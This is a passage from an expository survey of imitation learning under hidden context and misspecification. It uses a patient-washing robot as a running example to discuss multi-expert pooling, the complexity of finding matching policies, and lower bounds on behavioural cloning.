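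Joshi and colleagues also analyse a learner that gives k answers and succeeds if any of them is correct. It makes at most log|R| / log(k + 1) mistakes. Such a learner could offer both doses and let the person choose, but their algorithm picks its second answer to satisfy rules that reject the first. A rule that accepts both doses therefore doesn't lead the algorithm to offer both, and it would need the added information that people differ.

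For questions without a clear consensus, Joshi and colleagues recommend a fuller answer that conveys the uncertainty. An answer such as "The full dose, or half if you have a kidney problem" is correct for everyone who asks. But no single stroke is both light and firm, so the washing robot would have to ask the patient first.

### Knowing whose recording it is

Mixed recordings also arise when several experts with different priorities perform the same task, for example when one driver cares most about speed and another about safety. In *Split the Differences, Pool the Rest*, Sheebaelhamd, Viano and colleagues (2026) give each action a separate reward for each objective and assume that every expert is Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other policy does better on one objective without doing worse on another.

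Their counterexample to pooling has one state and three actions. Action 1 earns 1 for speed and 0 for safety, action 2 earns the reverse, and action 3 earns 5/6 for both. One expert always takes action 1 and the other always takes action 2. A learner that clones the pooled recordings takes each of these two actions half the time and earns an average of 0.5 per step on both objectives, 1/3 of a point less than action 3 earns. More data would not help. Neither expert ever takes action 3, so a learner could not discover it from the recordings alone, but one that knew which expert made each recording could at least imitate one of them accurately.

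Training on each expert separately wastes data, since experts often agree. Sheebaelhamd and colleagues prove that if two Pareto-optimal policies are neighbours on the boundary of what is achievable, a chain of other Pareto-optimal policies connects them, each differing from the last in one state. This suggests that experts may overlap a good deal, although the chain can be long. Their algorithm uses the overlap:

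1. Find the states in which recordings from different experts show different actions.
2. Put the data from all other states into a common pool.
3. Train one policy per expert by behavioural cloning, on that expert's own recordings plus the pool.

On the washing ward, the carer's sessions with each type of patient can count as a separate expert. The carer reaches for the arm the same way with everyone, so the reaching data are pooled, while the wiping data are kept separate by patient type.

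Let the experts agree in K_same states and differ in K_diff. With N state-action samples in total and N_i from expert i, the expected loss on each objective, on the scaled version of value, is at most

1 / (e(1 − γ)) · [ C_i K_same / N + K_diff / N_i ],

where e is 2.718. The factor C_i measures how well the pool covers the states that expert i visits. It is the largest ratio, over the agreed states, between expert i's visits and visits in the pooled data. If the experts visit these states equally often, C_i is 1. If only expert i visits some of them, C_i rises to N/N_i and the pool is no better than expert i's own data.

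With 1,000 states, a γ of 0.9 and a target loss of 0.05, learning from one expert's recordings alone would require about 73,600 samples. With twenty experts who visit the same states and differ in only 20 of those states, about 5,100 samples from each are enough. Sheebaelhamd and colleagues also prove a lower bound of the same form. For any method that learns from such recordings and must return a policy for each expert, some problem with two objectives forces a loss of the same order, up to a constant and a cap on the largest possible loss.

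In three simulated tasks, including one where a submarine trades off the value of a treasure against the time needed to reach it, behaviour cloning on the pooled data never reached the Pareto-optimal policies. Separate training and the new algorithm both reached them, but the new algorithm needed fewer samples. Its advantage grew when the experts' paths overlapped more.

These guarantees do not contain ε, so with labels the loss falls towards zero as recordings accumulate, even if one patient loves a touch that another cannot bear. The label must also be available when the robot is in use, because it determines which policy the robot follows.

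### Sorting recordings that have no labels

Sheebaelhamd and colleagues also show how to sort unlabelled recordings by expert. They draw a graph with a point for each action at each disputed state, and connect two points if the same episode contains both. If the carer washes both arms with the same pressure in a session, the light sessions connect "light on the left arm" to "light on the right arm", and the firm sessions connect the two firm points. Each connected group of points then belongs to one expert.

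With K disputed states, the probability that the graph leaves an expert's actions unconnected after N observations is at most (K − 1)(1 − p)^N, where p is the chance that a single observation links two neighbouring disputed states. If K is 20 and p is 0.01, this bound falls below 0.001 after 1,000 observations. The theorem assumes that links arrive independently. Each expert's actions also need links from that expert's own episodes, so p should be the rate for the expert with the fewest links. The lack of labels is therefore only a small disadvantage if the sole aim is to recover the experts' policies.

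The sorting requires every expert to act differently from all the others at each disputed state. Suppose one type of patient wants light, slow strokes, another wants light, fast strokes, and a third wants firm, fast strokes. The graph connects "slow" to "light", "light" to "fast" and "fast" to "firm", so all three types end up in one group. A robot that cloned this group would sometimes wash firmly and slowly, which no patient wants. Sheebaelhamd and colleagues leave the general case open because sorting becomes computationally hard.

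Even a perfect sort of the recordings does not show which group belongs to which patient type. That does not matter in their problem, where any Pareto-optimal policy counts as a success. The washing robot, however, would learn one light policy and one firm policy and have no basis for choosing between them for a given patient. If it tosses a coin, its value is 0.54 again. If it sees the patient's type and has one labelled recording, it can match both groups to their types and reach the carer's 0.81. With more types, it needs a labelled recording for all but one of them. Alternatively, each patient could choose between the policies, and the recordings would need no labels.

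The table compares the assumptions behind each approach with those behind the 2ε bound.

| Approach | Extra information | Guarantee | Compared with 2ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain matching | None to run it, but ε to know the bound | Loss of at most 2ε without context shift | The same |
| Worst-case rewards (Ruan and colleagues) | Which rewards are possible, and that the hidden variable affects only the reward and changes at every step | No loss if ν is zero or less | Independent of ε, but rarely available if the expert's actions vary within a state |
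| Causal adjustment (*Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*) | The causal diagram | A suitable choice of inputs if the diagram passes the test | None for a preference that affects both action and reward |
| Candidate rules (Joshi and colleagues) | A finite list that includes the true reward | Loss shrinks as demonstrations accumulate | Adds to 2ε if the reward depends on a missing fact |
| Labelled recordings (Sheebaelhamd and colleagues) | Whose recording each one is, and whom to follow in use | Loss shrinks towards zero | Better for any ε, given enough data |
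| Sorted recordings (Sheebaelhamd and colleagues) | Links within episodes, and experts who all differ at each disputed state | The same policies, without names | Better only once someone can say which policy to use |

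## 2021 to 2026: the cost of computing a matching policy

A learner that settles for matching the carer still has to find a matching policy, and the search can be slow. Tennenholtz and colleagues place imitation problems on a spectrum of "hardness" that rises as the reward depends more on the context. Their term refers to missing information, which a faster computer cannot supply, rather than to computing time. On the washing ward, for example, a matching policy takes no effort to find because tossing a coin before each session is enough.

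### Listing the matching policies one by one

Algorithm 3 in the paper by Tennenholtz and colleagues lists the deterministic matching policies, the set Υ:

1. Start with an empty list.
2. Find the deterministic policy with the lowest score, where the score is the total variation distance between its averaged occupancy measure and the expert's, minus λ times its distance from the nearest policy on the list. The distance between policies compares their occupancy measures context by context.
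3. If that policy is already on the list, stop and return a mixture that draws from the list at random. Otherwise add it and go back to step 2.

The number λ sets how strongly the algorithm favours new policies over repeats. Each distance is itself the result of a maximisation over functions g, so every round is a min-max problem like the one that adversarial imitation solves once. (The printed formula puts the maximisation for the distance between policies outside the minus sign, which would favour repeats. The proof uses the version above.)

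By Proposition 3, if Υ is finite, the mix of contexts is unchanged and λ is small enough, the algorithm finishes after exactly as many rounds as Υ has members. Detecting the first repeat takes one more round. With 20 equally likely contexts and a single decision between two actions, which the expert takes equally often, there are 184,756 matching policies, compared with 252 for ten contexts. At a minute per round, listing them all would take 128 days. With 40 contexts, there would be 138 billion matching policies, and listing them would take about 260,000 years.

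The rounds also have to be precise. In the 20-context example, a policy that takes action 1 in eleven contexts instead of ten has a mismatch of 0.05, and the proof needs λ to be below about 0.053 to exclude it. When only one matching policy is missing from the list, it differs from the nearest listed policy in two contexts, a distance of 0.1. With λ below that limit, the missing policy scores at most 0.0053 better than a repeat, and a neural network could easily miss a difference that small.

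Much of this work is unnecessary if the aim is only to average over the list. In the example, the average policy tosses a coin in every context. In other problems, the learner could stop early and average over the policies found so far. Tennenholtz and colleagues used this algorithm in their imitation experiments, but the 20 user traits in their recommender simulation vary continuously, which gives infinitely many contexts. Υ can therefore be infinite, and Proposition 3 may not apply.

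### Finding even one deterministic match

Now let the 20 contexts, or any number n of them, have unequal probabilities p₁, …, p_n that the learner knows. A deterministic policy assigns each context to one of the two actions. It matches a 50/50 split only if the probabilities of the contexts assigned to action 1 add up to exactly ½.

This is the partition problem, the task of splitting a list of whole numbers into two groups with the same sum. Dividing each number by the total turns any such list into an imitation problem. For example, the list 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 gives the probabilities 4/30, 5/30, 6/30, 7/30 and 8/30. Taking action 1 in the last two contexts and action 2 in the others corresponds to an equal split, because 7 + 8 = 4 + 5 + 6 = 15.

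The partition problem is NP-complete. No known algorithm solves every case in time polynomial in the length of the input, and one that did would also give polynomial-time solutions to a large family of other difficult problems. If the expert is deterministic, the learner knows that a match exists, but this does not make the search easier. An algorithm that quickly found a split whenever one existed could also be used to decide whether one exists, by running it up to its time bound and checking whether it has produced a valid split.

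With two actions, the difficulty comes from having to match high-precision probabilities exactly. If the probabilities are all multiples of 0.001, the learner can go through the contexts one at a time and track which of the 1,001 possible totals it can reach, which is quick even for hundreds of contexts. The learner can also find an approximate match easily by assigning each context in turn to whichever action has the smaller total so far. The totals never differ by more than the largest probability, so if no context has a probability above 5 per cent, the mismatch τ is at most 0.025 and adds at most that much to the loss. Rounding the probabilities doesn't help when there are many actions, because the problem then includes 3-partition, which is NP-complete even for small numbers.

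### Letting the policy randomise

A policy that may randomise needs no such search, even for an exact match. Suppose the learner knows the dynamics and the mix of contexts, and that there are finitely many states, actions and contexts. Let the unknowns be d(s, a, x), the frequency of each state-action pair in context x multiplied by the probability of x. They must be zero or more and satisfy

Σ_a d(s, a, x) = (1 − γ) ρ(x) ν(s | x) + γ Σ_{s′,a′} P(s | s′, a′, x) d(s′, a′, x) for every s and x,

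Σ_x d(s, a, x) = d_E(s, a) for every s and a,

where ν(s | x) is the probability that an episode in context x starts in s. The equation for each state and context ensures that the policy is in a state only as often as episodes start there or transitions lead there. The equation for each state and action is the matching condition.

All of these conditions are linear, so this is a linear program, and standard methods solve it in a time polynomial in the size of the tables. Dividing as before gives the policy:

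π(a | s, x) = d(s, a, x) / Σ_{a′} d(s, a′, x),

with any action allowed where the denominator is zero. Without context shift a solution always exists, because the expert's own frequencies are one. If the recordings are too few for an exact match, the learner can minimise τ instead, which takes one extra variable per state-action pair and keeps the program linear.

The 2ε bound does not require a deterministic policy, so it covers every solution of this program. The search was NP-complete only because the policy had to be deterministic. The policy also need not randomise much. The simplex method, a standard way to solve linear programs, stops at a corner of the set of solutions, where the policy randomises in at most as many state-context pairs as there are state-action pairs. In the partition example, it randomises in at most one context.

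On the washing ward, the solutions form a line with one free parameter, p, the share of light-touch patients who get a light touch. The same share of the other patients must get a firm touch, and the policy's value is 0.27 + 0.54p. Every p from 0 to 1 satisfies the matching conditions, so those conditions alone don't determine which one the solver returns. Designers with a candidate reward can make it the objective and compute the best and worst matching policies under it, whose values here are 0.81 and 0.27, before deploying the robot.

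Allowing randomisation gives up some information. Suppose four types of patient make up 1/15, 2/15, 4/15 and 8/15 of a ward, and the carer used a firm touch in 9/15 of the sessions. Only 1/15 and 8/15 add to 9/15. If the carer treats all patients of a type alike, those two types must want the firm touch, and the learner recovers the carer's whole policy without any labels. The linear program allows randomisation, so it might return a worse policy.

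In this one-decision problem, however, a shortage of recordings would limit this trick long before computing time did. Twenty types allow about a million deterministic policies, whose frequencies all lie between 0 and 1, so neighbouring frequencies are about a millionth apart on average. Telling them apart would take hundreds of billions of recordings, while a computer can try a million combinations in about a second.

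### Large and unknown environments

The linear program has one variable for each combination of state, action and context. The 15 by 15 grid with four actions and 100 layouts requires 90,000 variables, which is manageable. If the goal and the mine could be on any two squares, there would be 50,400 contexts and 45 million variables for each arrangement of the walls. When the state is a camera image, there are too many combinations to list.

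If the dynamics are also unknown, the learner has to practise, and adversarial imitation then has the same exploration problem as ordinary reinforcement learning. According to *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification*, the learner may in the worst case have to explore every path through the states to find the one that earns a reward. If the learner can follow the expert's path, it can need exponentially fewer interactions when it starts practising from states in the expert's recordings.

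If it is not, there may be no efficient method. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* quotes a theorem by Jia and colleagues (2024) for episodes of H steps with two actions. For any number C up to 2^H, there are C candidate policies and a family of environments in which finding a nearly optimal policy takes on the order of C queries to the expert or to a simulator. With 20 steps, C can be about a million. The theorem holds even if the expert gives the exact long-term value of an action. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that a lower bound of this kind also applies when experts reveal only which action they would take, since such answers contain less information.

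These bounds are on the number of interactions. With unlimited computing time, a few demonstrations may be enough. For example, *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* describes a tournament that compares every pair of candidate policies against the demonstrations. Its statistical error grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of candidates, but a million candidates would require about 500 billion comparisons.

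### When no available policy equals the expert

In large problems the learner must choose from a limited class of policies, such as those a given neural network can represent. If the expert's policy is not in the class, the problem is misspecified. In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) ask how close an efficient algorithm can come to the best policy in the class. Their learner has n complete recordings of H steps each and does not practise.

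They measure error by the squared Hellinger distance between the distributions P and Q of whole episodes,

D² = Σ_o (√P(o) − √Q(o))²,

where the sum covers every possible episode o. It is zero for identical distributions and 2 for distributions that never overlap. If the reward for a whole episode lies between 0 and 1, the learner's loss is at most D. The goal is a guarantee of the form

D²(learner, expert) ≤ C · (smallest D² in the class) + statistical error,

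with an approximation factor C that does not grow with H.

Behavioural cloning chooses the policy that gives the recorded actions the highest total log-probability. Language models learn to predict the next token in the same way. If the learner's policy class contains the expert's policy, the error shrinks as recordings accumulate, at a rate that does not depend on the number of steps, H. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that if the class does not contain the expert's policy, the error can be C times that of the best policy in the class, where C can grow in proportion to H.

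In a small example, the expert never randomises and the class contains two policies. The rare-fault policy copies the expert perfectly except in one episode in 1,000, where it gives each of the expert's actions a probability of 1/1,000. The common-fault policy gives the expert's first action a probability of ½ in every episode and copies the expert perfectly afterwards.

| | Rare-fault policy | Common-fault policy |
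|---|---|---|
| Average log-probability lost per episode | 0.0069 × H | 0.69 |
| D² | 0.002 | 0.59 |
| Most reward it can lose | 0.001 | 0.5 |

In episodes longer than 100 steps, cloning selects the common-fault policy, although it can lose 500 times as much reward as the rare-fault policy. This happens because the rare fault repeats at every step of a bad episode, and each repetition adds to the log loss. More recordings make cloning more likely to choose the wrong policy.

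The learner can avoid this if it has unlimited computing time. Rohatgi and colleagues adapt a method from statistics, the ρ-estimator, which compares each policy with every other policy on whole episodes. Its comparison function stays between −1 and 1, so one terrible episode cannot outweigh many good ones, and C is a constant. In the example, it would choose the rare-fault policy. But using it requires solving a min-max problem over products of H probabilities, which is impractical for large policy classes.

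Modifying the loss at each step does not achieve the same result. Rohatgi and colleagues construct a policy class in which any method that fits the policy one step at a time has an error of order H times that of the best policy in the class, even with access to the expert's policy up to that step. This evidence is limited because the best policy's error in their construction is only 2^(−H). For a horizon of 30, that is about a billionth, and multiplying it by 30 would hardly matter in practice.

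### A lower bound on computing time

A completely different algorithm might still be both fast and accurate. Rohatgi and colleagues examine this possibility using autoregressive linear models, a simple class in which the log-probability of the next action is, up to a normalising term, a weighted sum of known features of the input and the earlier actions. Cloning is efficient for this class, with a factor of order H.

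The lower bound assumes that a problem called learning parity with noise is hard. In this problem, each random string of n bits comes with a report of whether a secret subset of its bits contains an odd number of ones, but each report is wrong with some fixed probability, such as one in four. The assumption is that distinguishing these reports from coin tosses takes time nearly exponential in n. The fastest known algorithm takes about 2^(n/log n) steps. Cryptographers also rely on the problem being hard, though they often use weaker versions of the assumption.

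In the proof, the expert encodes the parity in a sequence of H actions. Each action fails to match the parity with probability so close to one half that one action reveals almost nothing, but all H together reveal a good deal. Some policy in the class imitates this expert closely on most strings. An efficient learner with a small C would therefore also have to imitate the expert well, and anyone could then use its policy to recover the secret subset.

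Under this assumption, and with at least as many features as steps, no polynomial-time algorithm achieves a factor of e^((log H)^(1−c)) for any fixed c above zero. This factor grows faster than any power of log H but more slowly than any power of H, so the result rules out a constant factor but leaves open a factor such as √H. It also applies to learners whose output is outside the class. It does not apply if the recordings include the expert's probability for each action, as they might when a small language model learns from a large one.

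Rohatgi and colleagues also show that more computing time can improve accuracy when there are two possible actions. Their algorithm cuts the sequence into chunks of K steps and applies a relaxed version of the ρ-estimator to each chunk, which reduces the factor to order H/K. Its running time is polynomial for a fixed K but grows roughly like 2^(K²), with further constants in the exponent. For a sequence of 1,000 steps, chunks of ten would reduce the factor from order 1,000 to order 100, but would require something like 2^100 operations. The algorithm is therefore impractical, but it is evidence that intermediate factors are possible.

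### What this means for hidden context

Rohatgi and colleagues name missing information as one source of misspecification. Suppose a washing session consists of ten wipes and the carer uses the same touch throughout. The robot's policy takes neither the patient's type nor the earlier wipes as input. Cloning makes each wipe light with probability ½, so on average 511 of every 512 sessions mix the two touches, which the carer never does. The cloned policy's D² is 1.91, close to the maximum, even though the policy class also contains a policy that always wipes lightly and has a D² of 0.59.

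In this case the large error does not necessarily lead to a large loss. The mixed sessions have the same averaged occupancy measure as the carer's, so the 2ε bound still applies. If the reward is a sum over wipes, the robot gets the same average reward as one that tosses a single coin per session. The Hellinger distance also covers rewards that depend on the whole sequence, such as those of a patient who hates sudden changes of pressure. Giving the robot a memory of its previous wipe would remove the misspecification, since it could toss a coin once and then repeat the same wipe.

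In the lower bound's hard cases, the learner sees every bit that the expert sees, and the difficulty is working out what the expert does with them. The bound therefore does not show that hidden preferences make imitation slow to compute. It is also consistent with the linear program's polynomial running time. In a sequence problem the state includes all earlier actions, so with two possible actions at each step there are about a trillion possible histories after 40 steps, and the program would need variables for each one.

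The result affects the imperfect-matching bound, 2 E[ε(x)] + τ, because τ is at most D. Suppose the patients' differing rewards contribute 0.06 to the bound, as in the earlier budget, and the best policy in the class has a D² of 0.0001. Ignoring statistical error, a learner with a factor of 1 keeps τ to at most 0.01 and loses at most 0.07. With a factor of 100, the bound on τ rises to 0.1 and the bound on the loss rises to 0.16.

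### Ways around the barrier

Xu, Yuan and Zhan (2026), in *Autoregressive Learning in Joint KL*, stop the approximation factor from growing with the horizon H by measuring error with the Kullback–Leibler divergence between whole episodes, which cloning minimises given unlimited data. This divergence is an exact sum of the errors at each step, and the factor can be as close to 1 as desired. The statistical error instead grows in proportion to H, and a matching lower bound shows that this is unavoidable. Xu and colleagues prefer this because more data can reduce statistical error but not the approximation factor.

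They call the growth under the Hellinger distance an artefact of the measure, but the example with two policies casts doubt on this. The average log-probability losses in that example are exactly the Kullback–Leibler divergences. For episodes of 200 steps they are 1.38 for the rare-fault policy and 0.69 for the common-fault policy, so by this measure cloning is right to choose the common-fault policy. Yet that policy can still lose up to half of the reward, while the rare-fault policy would lose at most 0.001. Using the Kullback–Leibler divergence gives a cleaner theorem, but the Hellinger distance describes this loss better.

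*Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* proves that the learner can practice efficiently under an additional assumption about the policy class. For every policy the learner might currently have and every reward it might consider, the class must contain a policy that captures nearly all of the available improvement, on average over the states the expert visits. If the class falls short by ε_Π, misspecification reduces total reward by at most H ε_Π. The class need not contain the expert's policy, but checking the condition for a neural network would be difficult.

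Viano and colleagues let the learner ask the expert what to do in the states the learner reaches. Their algorithm, OVI, needs a class of functions that includes the expert's long-term value for each action, which can be much simpler than the expert's policy. OVI fixes the policy for each step before moving on to the next, so the states reached at the next step don't change during training. The number of questions is polynomial but grows with H⁵ and 1/η⁴ for a target loss of η. For H = 10 steps and η = 0.1, those two factors alone multiply to a billion.

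The experiments needed far fewer questions. With ten rounds of questions, OVI did better than behavioural cloning, DAgger and a value-based method that used only recordings, and its advantage was largest when the learner's network was much smaller than the expert's. Viano and colleagues also prove that, under the same assumption, any method that doesn't question the expert needs an amount of data that grows with the number of states or with the complexity of the expert's possible policies.

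For step-by-step reasoning in language models, OVI updates the policy one token at a time instead of searching over complete answers, so it also avoids the exponential computing time of Joshi and colleagues' candidate-rule method.

On the ward, the carer's answer about a patient whose type is on the tablet would also give the robot the labelled recording it lacks.
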